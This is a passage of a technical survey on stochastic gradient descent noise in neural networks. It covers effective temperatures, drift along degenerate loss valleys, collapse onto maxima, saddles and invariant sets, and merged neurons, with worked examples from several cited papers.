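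In the narrow networks, the temperature was positive and rose steadily with the learning rate. The wide networks behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, between about 0.001 and 0.005 for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At lower rates, their loss and entropy kept falling throughout training, and the estimated temperature decayed toward zero. This fits a threshold that depends on the learning rate, though the experiments did not test Wojtowytsch's formula for it.

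The results are good evidence that the noise disappears in one case and remains in the other. They are weaker evidence that exp(−L/T) describes the narrow networks, because the slope dU/dS can look like a temperature even if different directions have different temperatures. In the earlier example with C = H, curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and τ = 0.001, the two directions have temperatures of 0.0005 and 0.000005. Raising τ increases both the loss and the entropy, and dU/dS is 0.00025, the average of the two temperatures. Because this slope also rises in proportion to the learning rate, the system would pass the test even though it has no single temperature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also acknowledge that they varied only the learning rate, used only plain SGD, and relied on an entropy estimate that may be biased in high dimensions.

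Sadrtdinov and colleagues also measured the gradients of individual batches, which levelled off at a positive size in the narrow convolutional network and shrank together with the full gradient in the wide one. At an exact fit, the size of a batch gradient should be proportional to the size of the full gradient. When the wide network was trained on all 50,000 images, the size of a batch gradient instead fell as the full gradient to the power 0.78, so the noise faded more slowly than the full gradient. With fewer images, the exponent approached one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the wide network was not overparameterized enough to meet the strict definition, and they could not tell whether its noise would eventually level off. A network can therefore classify its whole training set correctly and still lie between the two cases.

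### Estimating temperature from fluctuations and responses

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a stricter test from physics. A system in equilibrium obeys the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates its spontaneous motion to its response to a push. For example, a particle in a bowl wanders more at a higher temperature, but a given push moves it by the same average amount. Comparing the wandering with the response gives the temperature, and in equilibrium the result is the same however long after the push one measures.

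The model is a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points. It is simple enough that, when the numbers of examples and weights are both very large, the path of SGD can be calculated exactly. Whether a perfect fit is possible depends on the ratio of examples to weights and on the spread of the clouds. With six examples per weight and a penalty on large weights, no perfect fit exists, and SGD settles into a stationary state. In that state, a plot of response against loss of correlation is a straight line, so a single temperature describes the motion at all time gaps.

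This is better evidence for a temperature than a slope of loss against entropy is. If steep directions were much hotter than flat ones, motion along them would dominate soon after a push and then die away, which would bend the line. But the model is a favourable case, because the inputs within each cloud vary equally in every direction, while text and photographs vary far less evenly.

Mignacco and Urbani found that the temperature rose with the learning rate, as expected, but peaked at an intermediate batch size, which seems to contradict the η/B rule. The likely reason is that they sum the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. If each example enters the batch with probability b, the variance of the sum is proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero for an empty batch and for the full dataset, and largest at b = 1/2. For an average, the factor would be about (1 − b)/b, which falls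 steadily as the batch grows.

When a perfect fit was possible, the temperature fell to zero by the end of training, but the noise still affected which solution SGD found. Mignacco and Urbani started two copies of the classifier from the same weights and gave them different random batches, using a variant of SGD that keeps each example in the batch for a while. The copies stopped at different perfect fits, which were further apart when examples stayed in the batch for longer. Noisier runs also stopped in roomier parts of the set of solutions, with fewer examples exactly at the margin. The noise affected the outcome earlier, while it was fading, so exp(−L/T) with the final T cannot describe its influence.

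### Which case describes language models

Mignacco and Urbani wrote in 2021 that neural networks usually have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets before being adapted to particular tasks, often have too few. This limitation applies to the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text.

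Text has irreducible loss because the words so far rarely determine the next one. After "She opened the", a good model spreads its probability over "door", "window", "letter" and many other words. A model could remove this loss on its training text by memorizing it, but it has little opportunity to do so if it sees most passages only once. Gradient noise vanished on fresh data in the deep linear networks because the labels were exact, but it should remain on fresh text because the continuations are still unpredictable.

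The amount of noise that remains depends on the token. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the model assigns them their true probabilities, p and 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the difference between their scores then has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Weights that affect only predictable tokens, such as the rest of a long name after its first few letters, therefore have much less gradient noise than weights that affect tokens that are hard to predict. Irreducible loss keeps the total noise above zero, but the amount still differs between directions in weight space.

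Recent measurements of gradient noise support this account only indirectly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found the levelling-off in image classifiers in 2025, and the formula that Corlouer and colleagues tested in 2026 is for linear networks with Gaussian inputs. In both, noise remained where the best parameters left some error. A direct test would track a language model's gradient noise late in training, measuring it at fixed parameters on fresh text, and compare predictable tokens with those that have several plausible alternatives.

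Noise that remains also does not guarantee that SGD reaches its stationary distribution in one pass. Suppose the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, so that C ≈ H. A direction with curvature h then has temperature τh/2, which is nτh/2 times that of the ordinary posterior on n examples. One pass takes n/B steps of size η, so nτ is also the total training time t, and the implied 1/β is

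ht/2.

Over the same time, SGD multiplies its initial distance from the minimum along that direction by e^(−ht). If the direction is as hot as the posterior, ht is 2 and 14 per cent of the distance remains. Reducing this to 1 per cent requires ht = 4.6, which makes the direction 2.3 times as hot as the posterior. After one pass at a fixed learning rate, directions that no longer depend on the initialization are therefore hotter than the posterior, and colder directions still depend on it.

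In the earlier two-curvature example, one pass lasts nτ = 50 units of time. By then, the position along the steep direction, which was 25 times too hot, no longer depends on where it started. Along the flat direction, which was four times too cold, 61 per cent of the initial distance from the minimum remains. This calculation assumes plain SGD with a fixed learning rate, whereas language models usually train with Adam and a learning rate that falls toward the end. Lowering the rate reduces the temperature in every direction but also slows movement toward the minimum.

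The same language model can later lose its gradient noise if it is fine-tuned on a small dataset. Sadrtdinov and colleagues give such fine-tuning of large pretrained models as an example of overparameterized training. With a few thousand examples and many passes, a large model can memorize even the unpredictable words. Its probabilities for the training text then approach one, and the gradient noise fades even though the language is no more predictable.

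## Directions in which SGD receives no noise

Even when a network fits its data badly, SGD receives no gradient noise in directions that leave every prediction unchanged to first order.

### Null directions of F are null directions of C

Let v be a null direction of the Fisher matrix F at some parameters w. Then

0 = vᵀFv = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·∇f(xᵢ, w))².

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so v·∇f(xᵢ, w) = 0 for every training input. In squared-error regression, multiplying by the residual gives v·∇ℓᵢ = 0 for every example, and so v·∇L = 0 as well. It follows that

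vᵀCv = (1/n) Σᵢ (v·∇ℓᵢ − v·∇L)² = 0,

and Cv = 0 because C has no negative eigenvalues. The labels affect only the residuals, which multiply zero, so this holds for any labels. It also holds for a softmax classifier. Softmax gives every label a positive probability, so Fv = 0 forces the gradient along v to be zero for every possible label, including the one in the training set.

The converse fails at interpolation, where C is zero but F may not be. It can also fail when a network fits only some of its examples exactly. A weight that affects only the predictions on those examples receives no noise at a minimum of the loss, even though changing it would change the predictions.

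Large networks have many null directions. With one output and n training inputs, F has rank at most n, so a network with a million weights trained on 50,000 examples has at least 950,000 null directions at every point. Some come from symmetries, such as rescaling the weights of a normalized layer, or scaling up one layer of a deep linear network and scaling down the next.

The slope along v is zero for every example, so the gradient step has no component along v, whichever batch SGD draws. Only other parts of the update, such as weight decay or momentum left over from earlier steps, can move the parameters along v. Langevin dynamics still adds noise in this direction. At β = 1, n = 50,000 and η = 0.1, each step adds a variance of 2η/(nβ) = 0.000004. After 10,000 steps, a Langevin run has typically moved 0.2 along v, if the loss stays flat over that distance.

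To first order, SGD does not diffuse along v. This holds at w, but v may stop being a null direction once noise in other directions moves the parameters away from w.

### Two valleys with noisy labels

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, simulated SGD on models small enough to plot. Their models predict f = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights. The inputs and labels are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the labels are pure noise and the expected loss is ½Q² plus a constant. For these models,

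F = ∇Q∇Qᵀ and C = (1 + 2Q²) ∇Q∇Qᵀ.

Both matrices have rank at most one, because every example's gradient is parallel to ∇Q. With two weights, there is therefore a null direction at every point.

Two of the loss functions have a valley along the line w₁ = 0. In one, the loss rises quadratically on either side of the line, and in the other it rises as the fourth power of w₁. The direction along the line is a null direction in both, but SGD receives noise across the valley only in the quadratic case.

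| | Quadratic valley | Quartic valley |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (constants aside) | (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ |
| Noise variance across the line, at w₁ = 0 | w₂⁴ | 0 |
| Noise variance along the line, at w₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| λ on the line, away from the origin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| λ at the origin | 1/3 | 1/4, with multiplicity 2 |

In the quadratic valley, Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs at random points on the line. The runs moved slowly toward the origin, slowing further as they approached, and had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

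The runs zigzag along the valley. Suppose a batch kicks the weights from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), straight across the valley. The slope at the new point leans slightly toward the origin, so the path back curves and ends near (0, 0.99). A kick to (−0.1, 1) ends at the same place. Random kicks to either side thus produce steady movement in one direction. In general, a kick of size δ lowers w₂ by about δ²/w₂. The average squared kick is η²w₂⁴/B per step, which gives

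dw₂/dt ≈ −τw₂³.

With the settings reported for the quartic valley (η = 0.01 and B = 20), a run starting from w₂ = 1 would reach 0.98 after 5,000 steps and 0.5 after about 300,000. Momentum, which Corlouer and Macé used in some runs, speeds up the decrease.

In the quartic valley, 1,000 runs stayed spread out along the line after 5,000 steps. Runs that started exactly on the line could not move, because every example's gradient is zero there, so the runs that started off the line are more informative. They approached the line, partly because SGD drifts toward regions with less noise, and then stayed at a constant distance from the origin even though no barrier blocked them.

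Corlouer and Macé explain the difference by arguing that C is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum. For these models, the proportionality is exact at the minimum, where Q = 0 and both matrices equal ∇Q∇Qᵀ. Nearby, C still has rank one, while the Hessian generally has rank two. The proof from F avoids this problem because it does not rely on being close to a minimum.

They also tested models with one weight. The loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ has a regular minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀. They started 10,000 runs between the two minima with w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20. Within 500 steps, almost every run ended up at the degenerate minimum, which the posterior also favours.

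Large steps, rather than a temperature, probably explain this agreement. The curvature at the regular minimum is 16w₀⁴, or about 168, so η times the curvature is 1.68, close to the stability limit of 2. About a quarter of batches have inputs large enough to push this product past the limit. The local temperature ηC/(2B) is about 0.04 and the barrier is about 24 high, so crossing at that temperature would take time of order e⁵⁷⁰. Corlouer and Macé found that the sharpness of the regular minimum affected escape more than the barrier's height did, which also suggests instability.

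When both minima were degenerate, with loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, no run escaped from the less degenerate one, even with momentum. The posterior puts more mass near the other minimum, but the ratio grows only as n^(1/12), so a million times more data would multiply it by about three.

Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that toy models with one or two weights are far from real networks, whose training often stops before reaching any minimum. A single number, Q, also determines every prediction in these models. In a real network, a direction that doesn't affect the prediction for one input usually affects the predictions for others, so the noise should less often vanish completely at a point with nonzero residuals.

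### The posterior in the same valleys

With a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior for these models is proportional to exp(−nQ²/2). Integrating over w₁ shows how much probability lies at each position along the valley. Away from the origin, the quadratic valley gives

∫ exp(−½n w₂⁴w₁²) dw₁ ∝ 1/(√n w₂²),

and the quartic valley gives

∫ exp(−½n w₂⁴w₁⁴) dw₁ ∝ 1/(n^(1/4) |w₂|).

The posterior density rises toward the origin as 1/w₂² in the quadratic valley and as 1/|w₂| in the quartic one. These formulas hold only down to a distance from the origin of about n^(−1/6) in the quadratic valley and n^(−1/8) in the quartic one. The area under 1/w₂² down to that distance grows as n^(1/6), while the area under 1/|w₂| grows only as log n, so the posterior concentrates much less strongly near the origin in the quartic valley.

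The table shows the posterior probability of the outer half of each valley, where |w₂| is between 0.5 and 1, if the prior limits w₂ to between −1 and 1. If runs started evenly spread along the valley and never moved, 50 per cent of them would be in the outer half.

| Examples | Quadratic valley | Quartic valley |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17% | 36% |
| 10⁸ | 2.9% | 22% |
| 10¹² | 0.6% | 16% |

Corlouer and Macé compared the stuck runs with the posterior for 5,000 examples. The two disagree, but by this measure the gap is only between 50 and 36 per cent, and it grows very slowly with more data.

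The local learning coefficient λ explains the difference between the valleys. Halving both weights divides the loss by 2⁶ in the quadratic valley and by 2⁸ in the quartic valley. Near the origin, the area with loss below ε therefore shrinks as ε^(2/6) in the quadratic valley and as ε^(2/8) in the quartic one, up to a logarithmic factor. In the quadratic valley, λ falls from 1/2 on the line to 1/3 at the origin. In the quartic valley, λ is 1/4 everywhere on the line, including the origin, where the multiplicity rises from one to two.

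*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives learning coefficients twice as large as the standard ones. For a loss of w₁^(2k₁)w₂^(2k₂), it defines λ as the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, whereas the standard definition uses the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). The factor of two does not change which points are more degenerate, but it would matter when comparing the values with other estimates. Under either definition, λ is the same at the origin of the quartic valley as on the rest of the line, so telling them apart requires the multiplicity.

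### How noise across a valley causes drift along it

The zigzag in the quadratic valley is an example of a general effect that Blanc, Gupta and colleagues discovered in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). They studied networks that could fit every training label exactly, but added fresh random noise to the labels at each step. This noise keeps SGD moving back and forth across the valley of perfect fits. A restoring force keeps these movements small, but no such force acts along the valley, so small second-order pushes in that direction add up.

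They proved that a perfect fit attracts SGD only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

(1/n) Σᵢ |∇f(xᵢ, w)|².

This is the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries. At a perfect fit it also equals the trace of the Hessian, so SGD drifts toward flatter parts of the valley. For small steps, the drift is

dw/dt = −(τσ²/4) ∇∥ Tr H,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and ∇∥ is the slope along the valley. In the quadratic valley Tr H = w₂⁴ and σ² = 1, which gives −τw₂³, the same speed as the zigzag calculation. In the quartic valley, Tr H is zero along the whole line, so this drift has nothing to follow. The trace detects only quadratic curvature and cannot register the higher-order flatness that λ measures.

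SGD reaches the valley after about 1/η steps. Moving along it takes much longer. Each step moves SGD only about η²σ²/B along the valley, so the number of steps needed to travel a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η².

Blanc and colleagues saw both phases when they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without label noise, but with it fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η². They also fitted small networks to 12 points on a plane. Training with label noise gave simple curves that were much the same from run to run, while training without it gave curves that varied with the initial weights.

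Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from small local movements to long journeys. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. The strength of the penalty is ησ²/B, so the ratio η/B again controls the outcome, but as the weight of a penalty instead of a temperature. The penalty on a direction of curvature h is proportional to

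−(1/(2η)) log(1 − ηh/2),

which is close to h/4 when ηh is small. At ηh = 1 it is 39 per cent larger than h/4, and at ηh = 1.9 it is about three times as large. Large learning rates therefore discourage the sharpest directions more than the small-step theory predicts. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) finds a similar effect in a two-factor model, where a step size of a makes the drift faster by a factor of 1/(1 − a).

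Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the movement for any shape of noise. They let η go to zero while the number of steps grows as 1/η², and derived the equation that SGD follows along the valley in this limit. It contains two kinds of movement:

- Noise along the valley survives as a random walk. Isotropic noise therefore spreads SGD along the valley while also pulling it toward places where the product of the nonzero curvatures is small.
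- Noise across the valley survives only through its second-order push. Label noise has no component along the valley, so it causes drift without any random walk.

The paper's formula for isotropic noise has a factor of ½ in front of the pull, but its general equation implies ¼. The value ¼ is correct because it gives a long-run density of 1/w₂² in the quadratic valley, as the posterior does. With label noise, SGD moves toward the origin more and more slowly instead of settling into this density.

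The theorem requires the Hessian to have the same rank all along the valley, with positive curvature in every direction across it. This excludes the origin of the quadratic valley and the entire quartic valley. The drift can still lead to singular points. Li and colleagues applied their theory to a linear model in which each coefficient is written as u² − v² and only a few true coefficients are nonzero. SGD with label noise recovers these from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, where κ is the number of nonzero coefficients and d is the total. Gradient descent from a large initialization needs a number proportional to d. With κ = 10 and d = 10,000, these figures are about 92 and 10,000, constants aside. Most of the u and v are zero in the recovered solution, so small changes in them do not affect the predictions to first order. The drift approaches this singular solution from the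 regular part of the valley, which is the only part the theorem covers.

All this movement depends on noise that persists. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary minibatch SGD stays stuck at any perfect fit, however poor. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compared several kinds of noise of variance σ² near a perfect fit:

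- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, moves it along the valley in about 1/(ησ²) steps.
- Label noise takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps. At η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, this is 10,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for Dropout.
- Minibatch noise alone causes no movement on either time scale.

The noise can also come from the dataset itself. Blanc and colleagues point out that their method is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, with labels y + δ and y − δ. No network can fit both labels, so the residuals never disappear. Irreducible loss should have a similar effect, although the theorems assume label noise of equal strength for every example.

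Uneven label noise can reverse SGD's tendency to drift toward flatter regions. The direction of the drift depends on both the curvature and how widely SGD spreads across the valley. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) explains that SGD follows the slope of the product of the two, calculated as if the spread were fixed. When the noise is proportional to the Hessian, the spread is the same in every direction across the valley, and the product reduces to the trace of the Hessian.

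Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied deep linear networks with several outputs and found that SGD reaches the flattest solution only if label noise is equally strong in all of them. Otherwise it can reach sharper solutions, with no upper limit on the sharpness. They reasoned that SGD minimizes the fluctuations of its gradient, which differ from curvature when some outputs are noisier than others. They solved an approximate objective exactly, rather than SGD itself, but their experiments support the result. Four kinds of network, including transformers, ended at sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven, and switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening.

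*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* reports that networks keep moving through parameter space long after their performance has levelled off, and that the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of steps. This is compatible with drift along valleys, but distance alone does not show whether the networks are drifting toward flatter regions or wandering at random.

### How isotropic noise moves along a valley

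Larsson studied the same kind of movement with isotropic noise, and his theory includes the singular points that Li and colleagues had to exclude. In the notation used here, his process is Langevin dynamics at a low temperature T:

dx = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW.

His main example is the loss x₁^(2k₁)x₂^(2k₂), whose minima are the two coordinate axes. Suppose a run starts on the x₁ axis, away from the origin. Across the axis, x₂ quickly settles into its own stationary distribution, in which the loss averages T/(2k₂). The slope along the axis is 2k₁/x₁ times the loss, so on average x₁ follows

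dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)(T/x₁) dt + √(2T) dW.

The pull toward the origin grows without limit as the run gets closer, and the run reaches the origin with certainty. What it does next depends on the exponents:

- If k₁ is larger than k₂, the x₂ axis has the smaller λ. The run switches to that axis and stays on it, moving back and forth through the origin.
- If k₁ equals k₂, the axes have the same λ, and the origin differs only in its multiplicity. The run stops at the origin.

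Away from the origin, the quadratic valley corresponds to an exponent ratio of 2 and the quartic valley to a ratio of 1. With η = 0.01 and T = 1/5,000, which matches the posterior for 5,000 examples, a Langevin run starting from w₂ = 1 has a 50% chance of reaching the origin within about 105,000 steps in the quadratic valley and 180,000 in the quartic valley. These figures are rough because the equation for x₁ is accurate only at very low temperatures. Even so, SGD does not move in the quartic valley, while Langevin dynamics takes less than twice as long there as in the quadratic valley.

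Larsson's argument for this example is heuristic, but he proves a result for any nonnegative loss that is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. He divides the set of minima into strata, each containing the points with the same λ and multiplicity. He describes Langevin dynamics by its Dirichlet form, an integral that measures how fast the process changes smooth functions of its position. As T goes to zero, the suitably rescaled Dirichlet form converges to a limit on each stratum. This limit corresponds to a continuous random process that can leave its stratum only by reaching a more singular one or by leaving the region under study.

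This is strong evidence that isotropic noise moves parameters toward more singular points, but it does not prove that the parameters follow the limiting process. Larsson leaves open whether Langevin dynamics converges to that process and how to join the processes on different strata into one. The theorem does not cover networks with ReLU activations, because ReLU has a kink at zero and the resulting loss is not real-analytic.

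## Why SGD collects at points where its noise fades

Isotropic noise carries parameters toward singular points because it keeps moving them along the valleys of the loss. SGD can instead end up at singular points because its noise fades as it approaches them, so runs that come close may never leave. This fading violates the fourth premise of the temperature mapping, that the noise is the same at every parameter setting.

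### The factor 1/D

Let D(w) = τC(w) be the variance that the noise adds to a single weight w per unit of time. On a flat loss the only flow of probability comes from scattering:

J = −½ d(Dp)/dw.

Setting J = 0 makes Dp constant, so p is proportional to 1/D. If the noise variance is 100 times smaller in the left half of an interval than in the right half, SGD's density is 100 times higher on the left. A random walk takes about ℓ²/D to cross a region of width ℓ, so it spends more time where D is small.

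With a slope, the zero-flow density is

p(w) ∝ (1/D(w)) exp(−∫ 2L′(w)/D(w) dw),

which Corlouer and colleagues also used for the modes of deep linear networks. If D is constant, this reduces to exp(−L/T) with T = D/2. Otherwise the density peaks where L′ = −D′/2, which shifts it from the minimum of the loss toward quieter places. The factor 1/D arises because SGD computes each gradient at the weights it has before the step. If the noise strength depended on the midpoint of the step instead, the factor would be 1/√D.

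### A model with adjustable degeneracy

Let a model with one weight predict f(x) = wᵏx, where the inputs have a mean square of one and the labels are pure noise with variance σ². The loss is ½w²ᵏ plus a constant, and the local learning coefficient at w = 0 is 1/(2k), so a larger k means a more degenerate minimum. Near w = 0,

C(w) ≈ k²σ²w^(2(k−1)),

and the zero-flow formula gives

p(w) ∝ w^(−2(k−1)) exp(−w²/(kτσ²)).

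If the noise instead had variance σ² everywhere, the density would be exp(−w²ᵏ/(τσ²)). The two densities agree for k = 1. For k = 2, SGD's density contains the factor 1/w², whose integral around zero is infinite, so no constant can make the total probability one, and SGD decays to w = 0.

The table compares the two for τσ² = 0.001. The width is the distance at which exp(−L/T) falls to 1/e of its peak.

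| k | SGD's density near w = 0 | Typical size of w after a long time t | Width of exp(−L/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | stays around 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | w⁻² | shrinks as e^(−2τσ²t) | 0.18 |
| 3 | w⁻⁴ | shrinks as t^(−1/2) | 0.32 |
| 4 | w⁻⁶ | shrinks as t^(−1/4) | 0.42 |

When the minimum is more degenerate, exp(−L/T) is wider, but SGD still collapses onto the minimum itself and takes longer to do so. For k = 2, the logarithm of w falls at an average rate of 2w² + 2τσ². The first term comes from the gradient and the second from the noise, and the noise term is larger once w is below about 0.03. With η = 0.1, a typical run starting from w = 1 reaches 0.01 after about 6,000 steps. For k = 3, the noise shrinks faster than w does, and reaching 0.01 takes roughly five million steps. A run stopped before then may look as if it has settled at a positive w.

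### When noise overcomes a slope

The labels above contained nothing to learn. Suppose instead that y = ax plus noise, with a > 0, and the model is f = w²x. The loss is now ½(w² − a)² plus a constant, with minima at w = ±√a and a local maximum at w = 0. For small a, SGD near the maximum follows

dw = 2aw dt + 2σ√τ w dW.

Both terms are proportional to w, so this is a case of dx = μx dt + ζx dW, which mathematicians call geometric Brownian motion. Its logarithm obeys

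d(log x) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dW.

The term −ζ²/2 appears because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A gain of 10 per cent followed by a loss of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. A typical run therefore collapses to zero if

μ < ζ²/2,

even though the average of x over many runs grows as e^(μt). With μ = 0.1 and ζ² = 0.4, after 100 units of time the average has grown by a factor of about 22,000 and the median has shrunk by the same factor. A few very large runs account for the average.

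For f = w²x, μ is 2a and ζ² is 4τσ², so SGD collapses onto the maximum if a < τσ². Above this threshold, its density is

p(w) ∝ |w|^(a/(τσ²) − 2) exp(−w²/(2τσ²)).

The learned coefficient w² then has mean a − τσ² and variance 2τσ²(a − τσ²). The variance rises with τ, peaks at τσ² = a/2, and falls back to zero at the threshold. The table shows this for a = 0.01.

| τσ² | Mean of w² | Standard deviation of w² | Average excess loss |
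|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0014 | 0.0000010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 | 0.0000095 |
| 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0000375 |
| 0.009 | 0.0010 | 0.0042 | 0.0000495 |
| 0.01 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.0000500 |

Raising η/B from half the threshold to nine-tenths of it narrows the distribution but raises the loss. No temperature can reproduce this, because exp(−L/T) spreads out as T rises. The ordinary posterior also concentrates in a different place from SGD. With a million examples and σ² = 1, its density at w = 0 is about e⁻⁵⁰ times its density at the minima, yet SGD with τ ≥ 0.01 ends at w = 0.

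Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, solved the same problem in rescaled form. Their simulated runs switched abruptly from two clusters around the minima to a single point at the maximum, close to the predicted noise level. (Their printed formula for the density has a misplaced factor, but their threshold is correct.)

Collapse can prevent SGD from fitting chance correlations. In a training set of 50,000 examples whose labels are pure noise with variance one, the measured a typically differs from zero by about 0.0045. If the measured a is +0.0045, SGD fits this chance correlation at τ = 0.001 but not at τ = 0.01.

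The threshold is specific to k = 2. For larger k, the slope created by the signal fades as w^(k−1) near zero, while the inward pull from the noise fades faster, as w^(2k−3). Under the continuous-time equation, any small positive w therefore eventually moves away from zero, however noisy the gradients are, but it does so slowly because the slope there is nearly flat.

### Convergence to maxima and saddles

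Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, found the same effect without using a continuous-time equation. Suppose each example has the loss ½hw², where its curvature h is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average curvature is −0.5, so w = 0 is a local maximum. With η = 0.8 and a batch size of one, a step multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6. The average multiplier is 1.4, but one step of each kind multiplies w by 0.52, so typical runs shrink to zero. In general, SGD converges to the maximum if the average of

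log |1 − ηh|

is negative. In this example, that is the case for η between 0.5 and 1.28.

Ziyin and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of this example, and the weights concentrated at the maximum as predicted. They then added a quartic term to the loss, which created two minima at about ±0.71. No run settled at either minimum, even though many had started nearby. Lowering the learning rate below 0.5 lets SGD escape the maximum, though it may do so slowly. If h is instead 1 or −1.1, a typical w takes at least about 880 steps to grow by a factor of e at any learning rate up to 1, while gradient descent with η = 1 takes about 20.

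They also built a loss with four minima and added noise that vanishes at two of them. When the noise is strong enough, SGD can converge only to those two, which are sharper than the others. But they are also deeper, so exp(−L/T) would concentrate there too at low temperature. The example shows that SGD does not always favour flat minima, but it is weaker evidence against exp(−L/T) than convergence to a maximum is.

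The example from Ziyin and colleagues that most resembles a real network had one hidden neuron, f = w₂(w₁x)², and a single input whose label was −1 or 2 at random. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs reached the valley of global minima, where the loss is 2.25. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point with a loss of 2.5. Above about 0.108, the loss diverged. Trained networks often have some directions of negative curvature, which Ziyin and colleagues take as indirect evidence that large networks also end at saddles. However, such a network might not have escaped the saddle yet, and they describe their own constructions as toy examples.

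A follow-up, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, separates saddles where the gradient noise persists from "Type-II" saddles, where it vanishes in the escape directions. In a small ReLU network, runs left the first kind immediately but stayed near the second for a long time before leaving. Near a Type-II saddle with one escape direction, SGD converges to the saddle if and only if the average of log |1 − ηh| is negative. For small steps this means roughly

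η > −2E[h]/E[h²].

In the example with curvatures 1 and −2, this gives a threshold of 0.4, while the exact value is 0.5. When each batch has B examples and the average slope is small, the condition becomes η/B > −2E[h]/Var(h), which is again μ < ζ²/2.

They also prove that the average distance from a saddle does not shrink for almost every starting point, even when nearly all runs converge to the saddle. An escape guarantee based on averages can therefore be true even when a typical run does not escape. Many earlier guarantees do not apply here because they assume that the noise persists at the saddle.

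### Neurons that vanish or merge

In a network, symmetry creates many places where the noise must vanish. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Every example gives them identical gradients, so no batch can separate them. Chen and colleagues call a set of parameters invariant if SGD can never leave it, whatever the learning rate and batch size. They identify two common kinds:

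- Two neurons in a layer are identical.
- All of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are zero. This requires an activation function that is zero at zero, such as ReLU or tanh.

A network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons has 1,024 sets of the second kind and 261,632 of the first.

These sets consist of singular points. Swapping two neurons leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so the predictions are the same at mirror-image points on either side of the set where the neurons are identical. The slope of the predictions perpendicular to the set is therefore zero on the set, which makes every perpendicular direction a null direction of F. Close to the set, the noise in these directions is proportional to the distance from it, as in geometric Brownian motion.

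Chen and colleagues showed that, under label noise, a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight vanishes when |a| < τσ²/2, provided its activation function has slope one at zero. This threshold is half the one for f = w²x, where the same weight is both incoming and outgoing. They found the same threshold for each mode of a two-layer linear network, so noise can stop the network from learning weak modes at all. In Corlouer and colleagues' usual settings with label noise, the threshold τσ²/2 was 0.00025, far below the weakest mode's strength of 0.4. This is consistent with their finding that noise slowed the learning of modes but did not change the order in which the network learned them.

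A neuron with many weights can approach an invariant set from many directions, which makes collapse harder. Let r be the distance from the set, and suppose that the noise has variance ζ²r² in each of c directions leading away from it. The average drift of log r is then

μ + (c − 2)ζ²/2.

With one direction, the noise pulls SGD inward as before. With two it has no net effect, and with three or more it pushes outward. This also explains the c − 2 in Wojtowytsch's threshold for noise proportional to the loss. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives a trapping condition that includes both this limit and μ ≤ ζ²/2 for a single direction. Neurons in the wider layers of the image classifier VGG-16 have 4,608 incoming weights, so isotropic noise alone could not merge two of them. Merging requires noise concentrated in few directions, a loss that curves upward away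 from the set, or weight decay.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for merged neurons in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, because ReLU has extra symmetries. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights. Neurons in the same cluster also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory requires.

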